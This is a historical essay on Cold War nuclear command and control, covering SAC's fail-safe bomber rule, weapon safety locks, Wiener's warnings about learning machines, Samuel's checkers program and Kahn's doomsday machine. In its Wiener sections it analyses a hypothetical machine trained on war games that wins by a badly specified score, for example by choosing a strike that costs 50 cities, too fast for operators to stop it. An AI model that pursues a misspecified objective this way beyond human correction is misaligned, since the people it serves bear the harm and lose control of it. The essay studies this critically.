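1. Before take-off, each crew learned its route and a turning point along it, which varied from mission to mission.
2. If radar picked up something that nobody could identify, SAC's commander or a deputy could order the alert bombers into the air.
3. While the bombers flew towards their turning points, commanders tried to find out whether the alarm was real. They expected to recall the aircraft well before they got there.
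4. A crew that reached the turning point without a coded order to continue had to fly home.
5. A crew that did receive the order had to check it with its base and wait for confirmation. The order was supposed to come from the president, or from a group of senior officials in Washington if he was out of action.

The important rule was that crews turned back if they heard nothing. In SAC's tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft, so in a real war about five bombers in every hundred might have turned back by mistake. SAC accepted this somewhat weaker attack because the opposite rule, to attack unless recalled, was much more dangerous. With the same rate of radio failure, it would have sent five bombers in every hundred on to their targets after a false alarm.

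White expected future radars to report false targets, so he wanted to respond to an uncertain warning with bombers, which could turn back, rather than with missiles. On 1 March 1958 he instructed SAC to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency, under the fail-safe rule.

The protection was strongest before the turning point. *Time* reported that commanders could recall bombers until the crews dropped their bombs, but a recall at that stage depended on the crew hearing it. The rule also did not protect against a valid attack order sent by mistake.

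Eisenhower asked whether bombers could circle at the turning point to give him longer to decide. The Joint Chiefs liked the idea in principle, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*. But the war plan already used almost all the aircraft's range, which left few of them with enough fuel to wait. For most bombers, the president therefore had to decide by the time they reached the turning point.

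### The Soviet complaint

White claimed that launching bombers in this way did not carry "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. The Soviet government disagreed, and on 18 April 1958 it asked the United Nations Security Council for "urgent measures" to stop American bombers flying towards its borders with nuclear weapons (*Security Council Official Records, 817th Meeting*, 1958). Soviet officials used a news agency's account of an imaginary SAC flight as evidence. *Time* replied that no bomber had ever reached its turning point in an emergency launch caused by an unidentified radar signal.

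Eisenhower telephoned Quarles to say he was upset that the Defense Department had apparently approved the publicity behind the complaint. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records that Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, found that the fail-safe idea had been public since November 1957. State Department officials meanwhile drafted resolutions in case the Soviet Union offered one of its own. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter* includes a call for an inspection zone in the far north to guard against surprise attack.

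*Time* answered the accusation but not the underlying danger that Soviet commanders might mistake a precautionary launch for an attack. The turning point restrained only American crews and could not stop a frightened Soviet commander from acting. Quarles discussed the danger with the NSC in late May. The Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction, since the flights would stay clear of Soviet warning radars and the Russians would not recognise them for what they were. Yet Quarles conceded that each side would have some intelligence about the other's flights before any aircraft reached a radar network, and that this involved "a certain risk". Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, saw no need for a formal estimate of how Moscow might react. That seems complacent, since Moscow had complained to the Security Council only weeks earlier.

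### Iklé and the risk of one person

Positive control also depended on crews obeying orders. From September to December 1958, SAC tested an airborne alert called Head Start, which kept B-52 bombers from a base in Maine in the air around the clock. The bombers carried nuclear weapons from October. Burr (2010) cites Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot, who wrote that no electronic lock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Looking back, Clawson was amazed at how completely the system relied on the crews' integrity.

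Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst, examined this problem in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, dated 15 October 1958. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) call it a key document in the history of American nuclear safety. Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of environmental sensors. In a missile, such a sensor would complete the arming circuit only during launch, so a handling mistake on the ground could not arm the warhead.

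Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces a recollection in which Iklé said that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon. He had recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls. He remembered General Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, ordering immediate action on all his recommendations.

Things probably went less smoothly than that. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for many of the weapons' safety features, called the sensors "goofproofers". According to the National Security Archive, Air Force officers bluntly told the engineers that the service had no "goof off" personnel. In October 1961 Sandia was still recommending a two-person rule and coded controls, which would have been unnecessary if LeMay's orders had settled the matter.

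### How far this resembled a machine

Predelegation, like handing the decision to a machine, requires someone to describe in advance the circumstances that justify firing, and the description may not fit what happens. Lay's lone submarine would have been as hard for a programmer to handle as it was for the lawyers and officers writing the instructions. With human commanders, however, Eisenhower could send Gates to explain the intent of the rules as well as their wording. A commander who received a strange report could also doubt it, telephone another headquarters, or wait.

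A fixed rule was sometimes safer than human judgement. A bomber crew that reached its turning point without an order to continue had to go home, even if everyone on board was convinced that war had begun. This rule protected well against false alarms. A commander who lost contact with Washington was in nearly the opposite position, because the loss of contact could give him the authority to use nuclear weapons.

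Doubt also requires time and an independent source of information, and an air-defence commander might have neither. When *U.S. News* asked Partridge whether he had to wire Washington before using a nuclear weapon, he said no, but added that his people would probably be on the phone "when the thing went off".

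## Wiener's warning about machines trained on war games, 1948–1964

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worried that governments would one day give machines the kind of instructions Eisenhower gave his commanders, and that the machines would follow them to the letter. Eisenhower could send his defence secretary to explain to commanders what he meant. Wiener had spent part of the Second World War on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire, predicting where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Afterwards he openly refused to do more military work. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) named the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in which feedback is a central idea.

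### Dubarle's governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*), reviewed *Cybernetics* in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, a few weeks after the book appeared (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010). He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out the most likely course of events. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game, in von Neumann's sense, and could offer all the other players a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

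Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. One obstacle was the volume of data. Another was that he thought human affairs were like a game with incomplete rules that change as the players react to each result. His example was the Gallup Poll, which had just failed to predict the American presidential election. He thought predictions would be stable only if most people were too ignorant to resist a skilled player, or were willing to leave their decisions to a few others. He suggested that cybernetics teams recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

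Wiener (1950) took the review seriously in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the 1954 revision, he argued that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared that a group of people might use it to control everyone else, or that leaders might govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought that a sort of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. This was a mechanical way of making policy that groups of officials had taken from game theory, rather than a single computer.

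Wiener took his military example from Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had proposed a chess-playing machine and suggested that it might lead to one that could evaluate military situations and find the best move. Wiener insisted that Shannon was "not talking moonshine". He compared a decision machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He thought a machine that learns was more like the djinnee that a fisherman lets out of a bottle, because nothing would oblige the machine to make the decisions its owner would have made.

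Wiener later dropped this division. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he expected learning machines to be "literal-minded" too, and by then he could base his argument on a real learning program.

### How a checkers program came to beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote checkers programs in his spare time. In 1955 he completed the first one that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains how it worked.

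No computer could follow every possible game to its end, so the program usually looked three moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and went further if a capture was pending. It scored each resulting position, then worked backwards from these scores to choose its move by the minimax rule, which assumes that the opponent will always pick the move that is worst for the machine.

The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as control of the centre and freedom to move. Wiener supposes that a program might weight command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 10:3:2, or alternatively 9:4:4. If an imaginary move A gives advantages of 2, 1 and 0 on these features, and move B gives 1, 2 and 2, then A scores 23 and B scores 20 with the first set of weights. With the second, A scores 22 and B scores 25, so changing only the weights makes the program switch from A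 to B.

Samuel's program changed its own weights by playing against itself:

1. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move. The other, Beta, kept the same weights for the whole game.
2. Alpha compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead from the current one.
3. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low. Alpha then gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse.
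4. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. A feature that repeatedly proved the least useful went to the bottom of the reserve list, and another took its place.
5. When Alpha won, Beta received its weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set its most important weight to zero, to get it out of a rut.

In the first 28 test games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its learning was erratic, partly because bad moves by the opponent often misled it. After some changes to the procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had written its program.

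Beating Samuel at checkers was a modest standard because, according to Wiener, Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. Samuel's follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports that even a greatly improved version could not outplay the masters. Still, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a while, which would have been hard to explain if he had foreseen everything it would do.

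Samuel's program could not learn its own goal, so he fixed the rule that it was good to be ahead in pieces. If he had reversed the sign, it would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice would only have made it better at that. A footnote describes another possible failure. Alpha adjusted its weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones, so it could have achieved perfect agreement by using only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its play would then have been worthless. Samuel had to think of this problem himself, and his fixed rule prevented it.

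### From checkers to nuclear war

Wiener applied all this to nuclear war in a lecture at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, published a version on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) wrote that it was "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program "the pushing of the button".

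1. A learning machine needs a record of past games. Nobody could supply one for nuclear war, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The weapons would also change too fast for old wars to be much use.
2. The programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, as armies train their commanders and staff officers.
3. A war game has rules for deciding who has won. During training, these rules take the place of what the country actually wants.
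4. The machine learns whatever policy wins under the rules. If they leave out something that matters, it may win on points and destroy the country.
5. The machine may act so quickly that people cannot find the mistake and intervene in time.

The second step is hard because a war has neither definite rules nor a definite goal. Samuel chose checkers partly because it has both, and he warned that many economic problems lack definite rules. A war game also needs somebody to play the enemy, and Wiener had already remarked that a badly chosen set of opponents could ruin a good learning machine. In the *Science* article he pointed out that Nelson and Napoleon had planned against the known weaknesses of particular enemies rather than against a perfect opponent. American programmers had no record to show how Soviet leaders would fight a nuclear war, and SAGE's taped raids had a similar weakness.

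### An illustration: the cities nobody scored

Wiener gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how the third and fourth steps work. Suppose a war game awards 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and deducts 1 point for each base lost. Cities do not affect the score because the designers were interested in the contest between the two air forces. A surprise strike would destroy 80 enemy bases, but the enemy's reply would destroy 100 bases and 50 cities. The strike scores 80 × 10 − 100 = 700 and restraint scores 0, so a machine that learned from this game would prefer the strike.

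The obvious fix is to deduct *c* points for each lost city. The strike then scores 700 − 50*c*, so restraint scores higher only if *c* is more than 14.

| Points deducted for each city lost | Score for the strike | Score for restraint | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0 | Strike |
| 10 | 200 | 0 | Strike |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 20 | −300 | 0 | Restraint |

The machine would still have recommended the strike if its designers had remembered to count the cities but treated losing one as no worse than failing to destroy an enemy base. Someone has to decide how many bases a city is worth, because the machine cannot learn that by playing more games.

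A good scoring rule can also fail if the game predicts the wrong losses. Suppose that each lost city subtracts 20 points and the game predicts that 30 will be lost. If the strike then scores 100, it wins, but if 50 cities are actually lost, its true score is −300. Wiener suspected that forecasts would underestimate losses, because people who predicted the least secondary damage could present themselves as patriots, while generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose if everyone agreed that war was self-destructive. He named nobody, and this is more an accusation than a finding. But he was right that the forecasts were conjecture, since no one had experienced a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

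Designers could forbid certain results instead of scoring them. Wiener distinguished a preference, which a learning machine may change, from a constraint, which its builders fix permanently. A constraint against losing any city would rule out the strike. But it would not help after an enemy attack if every remaining option involved losing some. The example favours restraint too much, because its score of 0 assumes that the enemy does not strike first and so leaves out the fear of surprise attack that Schelling analysed.

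### The patient, the broom and the slave

Wiener argued that a switch to turn the machine off would not be enough if the machine worked too fast for its operator to tell whether it was going wrong. He compared the operator to people with locomotor ataxia, who may have nothing wrong with their muscles or motor nerves but cannot stand up because they do not receive accurate sensations of the position of their limbs.

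This argument is strong for machines that act in real time, such as one that has to respond to a missile warning within fifteen minutes. It is weaker for planning, because generals who had a year to study a computer's war plan could count the cities it targeted. Wiener's partial answer was that automatic programming deprives designers of an effective understanding of how the machine reaches many of its conclusions. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but thought they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. Samuel could at least inspect his program, which regularly listed its 12 leading features, but nobody can tell from a list of weights which move the program will choose after searching a large number of positions.

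In Goethe's poem, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the words that stop it. Unlike the patient with ataxia, he can see what is going wrong, but he has no means of stopping it. Wiener added that if the boy had had to look up the charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. The practical lesson is to prepare a way of stopping the machine before starting it. Once nuclear missiles are in flight, it may be impossible to prepare one.

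Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles that nobody would buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This could happen even if the machine were not especially fast, because news of the result arrives slowly, as it might in a nuclear war that had destroyed communications.

The comparison with slavery is less successful. Wiener argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that nobody can be completely both. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman owners. But Samuel's program, unlike a slave, had no interests of its own. The machine in the war-game argument is dangerous because it does exactly what its score rewards, so complete obedience would not make it safer. The comparison does support the narrower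 point that a machine is worth having only if it finds methods its owner would have missed, and that an owner who could not have found a method may also be a poor judge of it.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

### Fail-safe devices and the wish to avoid blame

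*God and Golem, Inc.*, based on lectures that Wiener gave at Yale and a seminar near Paris, both in 1962, repeats the war-game argument in stronger terms. Wiener writes that a machine set to win will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmers include survival in the definition of victory. People normally pursue a goal by checking their progress and turning back if necessary. If they build the whole process into a machine and cannot inspect it until the end, they must foresee every difficulty at the start.

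The book also discusses the popularity of fail-safe devices, which engineers design to do as little harm as possible when they break down. A pump that is going to fail should empty itself instead of exploding. Wiener considered such devices necessary but far from sufficient, because an engineer can make a failure safe only if somebody has already recognised the danger. The designers of SAC's positive control, for example, had false alarms in mind, so the system would not have helped if a president had ordered an attack because a badly scored war game recommended one.

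A president would still have made the decision in that case, but Wiener doubted that this was much comfort. He thought machines were attractive partly because they let people avoid responsibility for a terrible decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective and that nobody fully understands. He compared this to the custom of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. He predicted that the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war would ease his conscience in the same way. If he was right, a machine that only advises could have nearly as much influence as one that decides.

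Wiener called the programming of war games by artificial criteria of success "top-level foolishness" in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before he died. He wanted computers to show leaders what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and especially when not to push it. This would keep a person in charge of the decision. His objection to war games would still apply, though, because a computer's advice against war would also rely on somebody's guesses about what a nuclear war would do.

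### Objections

Wiener had little evidence that anyone was building the machine he described. In the *Science* article he wrote only that automata "of a non-learning character are probably already in use" in this field. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or the Soviet Union was toying with learning machines to choose the moment for a nuclear attack. Later, in the U.S. News & World Report interview, he had "no doubt" that somebody was considering it, but his only reason was that such ideas were current. He grew more confident without citing anything new, and because he had refused military work, he was not well placed to find out. The Air Force did use computers for war games, but Wiener gave no example of a program that learned from them. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) fairly calls the nuclear machine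 in the 1960 article a hypothetical situation.

Wiener's warning is conditional and doesn't require the machine to exist, so this objection damages him as a witness more than it damages his argument. A more serious difficulty is that people can change the rules. Planners who saw their computer recommend losing 50 cities would presumably correct the scoring and run the game again. Samuel did much the same when his program learned badly. He adjusted the procedure, and he could restore an earlier version by hand. The mistake in the invented war game is so obvious that anyone who read the results would probably notice and correct it.

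But Samuel could tell when his program was playing badly, because it lost games, and he could compare its moves with those that checkers masters recommended in books. War planners would have had no such test. They might notice that the score left out cities but miss that it gave too little weight to famine, disease or the chance that an enemy would misread a precaution as an attack. The freedom to change the rules is therefore a good defence against mistakes that people can recognise beforehand, but a much weaker one against other mistakes. Wiener thought the same about fail-safe devices.

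In a published reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, and attributed its apparent intentions to its programmer. All of this is compatible with the war-game argument. Wiener agreed that in one sense the designer puts everything into the machine, but he denied that the designer must have foreseen all the habits it would acquire. Samuel (1981) remained unconvinced, writing in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. However, Samuel was judging the general effect of computers on human progress and did not discuss nuclear war.

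The danger also probably does not depend on the machine's ability to learn. A program with fixed weights would choose the same disastrous strike if its score ignored cities, and so would a staff of officers whose superiors rewarded them only for bases destroyed. Learning makes the problem worse mainly because the machine may find a way to win that its programmers never considered and so did not forbid. Wiener recognised the wider problem in the 1950s, when he wrote that armies and corporations could be machines "of flesh and blood" and would give wrong answers if people asked them the wrong questions. An officer in such an organisation could at least object to the question, if his superiors were prepared to listen.

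## Herman Kahn's doomsday machine, 1960

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, described a computer that would count nuclear explosions over the United States and, at a fixed number, set off a device that killed everyone on Earth. It was much simpler than the machine Wiener feared, since it would not learn or compare options. Kahn made it up to argue against it, but the threat to kill everyone was already ten years old.

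### Szilard's dust and Teller's Sundial

Early in 1950 President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February four scientists discussed it on American radio. The transcript is *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950). Hans Bethe, who had directed theoretical physics at the wartime bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, warned that neutrons from hydrogen bombs would create radioactive carbon in the air, and that the carbon from enough explosions might make life impossible for five thousand years.

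Leo Szilard, another pioneer of nuclear physics, thought this would take a very large number of bombs. He suggested an easier way, which was to add an element that absorbs neutrons and stays radioactive for about five years. The radioactive dust would drift around the world and slowly settle. Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be more than enough to kill everybody. He did not name an element when he described the scheme, but the weapon became known as the cobalt bomb.

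Harrison Brown, a chemist, asked whether any nation would kill everyone rather than accept defeat. Szilard did not know, but he thought a country losing a long war might threaten to do it, and that the winning side would not dare to advance. The bombs would not have to reach the enemy. Killing only Russians or only Americans with fallout would depend on the winds, so Brown concluded that it was easier to kill everyone than just some people, and Szilard agreed. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many scientists were now worried about public hysteria over exaggerated accounts of the bomb.

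Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors, was more interested in size. Wellerstein (2012), in *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, repeats a colleague's story that Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard at Los Alamos during the war. He listed the delivery method for the largest as "Backyard", because it would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it was detonated.

In July 1954 Teller told the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two much larger designs, according to Wellerstein (2021), in *An unearthly spectacle*. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. One shocked adviser said it would contaminate the Earth. The committee's chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, dismissed the proposal as an advertising stunt.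 Livermore still worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place.

Fires from Sundial would probably not have killed everyone. A 1963 study that Wellerstein cites estimated that a 10,000-megaton explosion 28 miles up could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, roughly the size of France. Teller also proposed only a bomb and no rule for when to use it.

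### Three imaginary machines

Kahn set out the rule in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which was based on his Princeton lectures. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt in Air Force Magazine, includes his descriptions of three devices, which he called "almost caricaturized".

Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine would cost perhaps $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. Its owners might bury it thousands of feet underground to protect it from attack. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors all over the United States would trigger the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn called this an apparently "ideal" Type I deterrent, one that prevents a direct attack on the United States.

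The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extended the threat to lesser offences. Kahn called deterring severe aggression against somebody else Type II deterrence, and deterring smaller provocations Type III. The computer would be given all the information it needed to be "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States would then publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, or for China, listing every prohibited act in great detail. The computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation.

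With a Homicide Pact Machine, a failure of Type I deterrence would automatically lead to the destruction of both sides, but the machine would not deliberately kill everybody else. In an article that autumn, Kahn called it the Suicide Pact Machine. He remarked that policy-makers found it more acceptable than a Doomsday Machine because they would be killed by the enemy's weapons rather than their own. It worried him that some people no longer found this view bizarre.

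Writers disagree about where Kahn got the idea. Louis Menand, in a 2005 *New Yorker* essay, credits him with the name but traces the device to *Red Alert*, Peter George's 1958 thriller. P. D. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, treats Szilard's cobalt bomb as the original doomsday device and *Red Alert* as its most famous use in fiction before the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Kahn wrote in autumn 1960 that he had been discussing the machine in briefings for two years, so he may have started at about the time the novel appeared, and the dates do not settle the question. The central threat was certainly Szilard's, though in his version the losing government could still decide not to carry it out. Kahn's computer and sensors would remove that choice.

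### Six tests of a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. In his autumn article, *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (Kahn, 1960), he judged that both Doomsday Machines would probably do better than any existing or proposed weapon on every criterion except controllability.

Kahn thought that nothing could be more frightening than a doomsday machine. An enemy could hardly destroy it in time, because the signal to fire would travel faster than the shock wave from an attacking bomb. It would fire automatically, so no human could stop it by losing their nerve or giving in to threats. It would be persuasive because anyone could understand it, and cheap compared with what the United States already spent on weapons. Kahn also thought that an accident was less likely than with missile submarines or bombers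 on airborne alert, because a simple machine has fewer parts that can go wrong.

Kahn did not score the Homicide Pact Machine on each test. He wrote only that it had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. Its column in this table is inferred from the forces each side would need to destroy the other.

| Test | Doomsday Machine | Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine | Homicide Pact Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
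| Frightening | Yes | Yes | Yes, though other countries might survive |
| Inexorable | Yes | Yes | Less so, since weapons must survive and reach their targets |
| Persuasive | Yes | Yes, according to Kahn | Yes, if the forces look able to survive |
| Cheap | Probably | Probably | No, it needs a large nuclear force |
| Not accident-prone | Better than existing forces | Better than existing forces, according to Kahn | No better than existing forces |
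| Controllable | No | No | No, but a failure kills fewer people |

Kahn seems to have rated the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine too generously. Its computer would have to determine whether a border incident or an arms shipment broke the code, and Kahn expected the first difference of interpretation to end the world. That fault makes the machine neither persuasive nor safe from accidents.

The plain Doomsday Machine is harder to criticise for its risk of accidents. It would count explosions, so the clouds and ice suspected of setting off alarms on the DEW Line could not trigger it, and it would not have to act within fifteen minutes of a warning. But Kahn did not pursue a problem with the threshold of five explosions. An enemy could explode four bombs without triggering the machine. Lowering the threshold to prevent this would make it easier for a third country or an accident with American weapons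 to set the machine off. Kahn did mention errors in the computer's program, and he conceded that the risk of accidental or unauthorised firing would still be too high to accept.

Kahn's first objection about control was that a failure would kill too many people "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Putting a person in charge of the trigger would not be enough, because he did not believe that the United States or its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the entire world. His objections therefore applied to the size of the explosion as much as to the computer.

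Kahn wrote that the machine was unacceptable, and that most leaders would sooner surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy one, though many people came to believe he had recommended it. He used it to expose a fault in the way people argued for real weapons. A military briefing that covered only the first five tests would make the Doomsday Machine look like the best deterrent available. Kahn wrote that either some of the weapons then under discussion were also unacceptable or people were talking about them in the wrong way, and "very likely both". The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* explains that the machine was ideal only for someone who really believed in massive retaliation, the policy of threatening an all-out nuclear reply to aggression.

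Kahn had once hesitated to discuss the machine in case "some overenthusiastic colonel" tried to order one. But senior officers disliked it, partly because it might lead to a fourth armed service, and senior civilians disliked it even more. Kahn was disturbed to find exceptions among some intellectuals, especially certain scientists and engineers, who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

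### Binding oneself in advance

Those scientists and engineers had some logic to their argument. Suppose losing West Berlin would do the United States 5 points of harm and a nuclear war would do 100. Once Soviet troops had taken the city, starting a nuclear war would only add to the harm. A Soviet planner who understood this would doubt an American threat to start one. But if a machine would respond by starting the war whatever the president wanted, the planner would leave Berlin alone.

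In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) applied the same kind of analysis to everything from massive retaliation to taking the right of way from a taxi. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg listed four ways a threatener can make a threat plausible: "binding himself irrevocably", putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appearing to be irrational.

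A machine that binds its owner is useful only if the other side knows about it, believes that nobody can switch it off, and can still avoid the punishment. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, compares a deterrent threat to a tripwire, which its owner sets up and then leaves alone, so the next move is the opponent's.

Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine, and the first paragraph of each country's criminal code would probably forbid the other to have one. Once both machines were working, neither country could obey the other's code, so each would race to publish first. Many people would regard building the machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, and some would think it worse than an attack because it might kill more people.

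### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's alternative, described in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was to threaten a risk of war instead of a certain war. The threatener does something that might lead to disaster, such as moving troops into a disputed area, and does not fully control what happens next. The threat can be credible even if nobody believes the threatener would choose disaster deliberately.

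History News Network illustrates this with two people tied together at the edge of a cliff. If one gives in, the other wins a large prize. A threat to jump is not believable, because both would die. But one of them can dance closer and closer to the edge. To win, that person only has to show that they will accept a higher risk of falling than the other will.

In the Berlin example, the United States would lose 5 points by giving in and 100 in a war, so it would rather accept any risk of war below 5 per cent than give up the city. If the Soviet Union would lose only 3 points by backing down and 100 in a war, it would prefer to back down once the risk passed 3 per cent. An American action that created a 4 per cent risk could therefore succeed, although a threat of certain war would not be believable. Kahn accepted part of this reasoning. *Herman Kahn* (John Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection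 of extracts from his books, includes his suggestion that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage.

The method is dangerous because the risk has to be real. If governments went through twenty crises with a 4 per cent risk of war in each, the chance of at least one war would be about 56 per cent. Governments would also have to guess the risk. The owner of Schelling's black box could tell the other side the exact odds on the roulette wheel, but nobody can calculate the odds that a convoy or a naval blockade will lead to nuclear war. If the Soviet Union in the example thought the risk was 2 per cent when it was 4, it would stand firm, and both sides would go on running the higher risk.

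### How reliable would the machine have to be?

Kahn asked how many lives a country should be willing to risk for better deterrence, if risking all three billion people on Earth was unacceptable. He thought the United States and its allies reluctantly accepted the possibility of one or two hundred million deaths, partly because they regarded it as remote, but would hesitate over a more reliable deterrent that risked ten times as many lives.

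Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that without the machine there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack each year, and that an attack would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 0.02 × 100 million, or 2 million deaths a year. A machine that would kill 3 billion people reduces the expected loss only if its yearly chance of firing is below 2 million ÷ 3 billion, or about 0.067 per cent. That limit is about one firing in 1,500 years, including both accidental firings and responses to attacks the machine failed to deter.

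| Arrangement | Yearly chance of an attack | Yearly chance of accidental firing | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 2% | None | 2 million |
| Machine that never misfires | 0.05% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| Machine with a small accident risk | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |
| Machine with a slightly higher accident risk | 0.05% | 0.05% | 3 million |
| Machine that deters every attack | 0% | 1% | 30 million |

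Even a machine that never misfired would have to prevent more than 29 out of every 30 attacks to be better than no machine. A 95 per cent success rate, remarkable for any other deterrent, would not be enough. Nobody could check such small probabilities from experience, because the first failure would kill everyone.

The calculation understates the case against the machine, because it counts the end of humanity as only thirty times as bad as an attack that kills 100 million people and leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. A machine that just met the limit would have about a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone within fifty years. Most people would probably refuse it even if it slightly lowered the expected number of deaths. Kahn reported a similar preference when people had to choose between two defence systems. Most chose a system that was safe from accidents but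 vulnerable to a clever attack over one that could not be defeated but carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war.

### Would anyone build one?

Kahn expected neither superpower to build the machine. Apart from moral objections and a natural dislike of weapons aimed at one's own population, his main reason was that both were "status quo powers". The United States already had a great deal to lose. The Soviet Union also had much to lose, and it expected to gain a good deal more without running excessive risks.

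Kahn considered three exceptions. A country might build a machine inadvertently, but he thought this unlikely because the device was so hard to make and public discussion was alerting leaders to the danger. A satisfied power might change its mind in a crisis, but the crisis would be over before it could finish the project. He worried most about a determined country dissatisfied with its position, which he thought might become the most important problem within one to three decades.

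Cost was a weaker safeguard than Kahn hoped. He thought enthusiastic engineers were unlikely to get a project started as long as it was expensive, but his price of $10 billion was slightly below one estimate for SAGE. The explosive would have cost far less. Mann (1962), in *Three Ways To End Life On Earth, According To 1962*, estimated that a 1,000-megaton bomb would need 50 tons of heavy water, worth a few million dollars at $20 to $30 a pound. Heavy water is one-fifth heavy hydrogen by weight, so the 500 tons of heavy hydrogen in Szilard's calculation would have cost between $100 million and $150 million at those prices. Time, reporting on an article by the physicist W. H. Clark, also found it disturbing that bombs close to doomsday size were fairly cheap and simple to build.

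Public discussion did not work entirely as Kahn expected either. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb designed to yield 100 megatons, at half its full power. Some of the scientists later recalled that foreign press speculation in May 1960 about far larger bombs had partly inspired the design. Wellerstein writes that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reportedly wanted the bomb to hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles". One such bomb could not have ended human life, but the leader of a supposedly cautious power had evidently wanted it largely for the fear it would cause.

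No country is known to have built the device Kahn described. A secret one would have deterred nobody, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that none exists. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation, but it was meant to launch ordinary nuclear missiles at an enemy.

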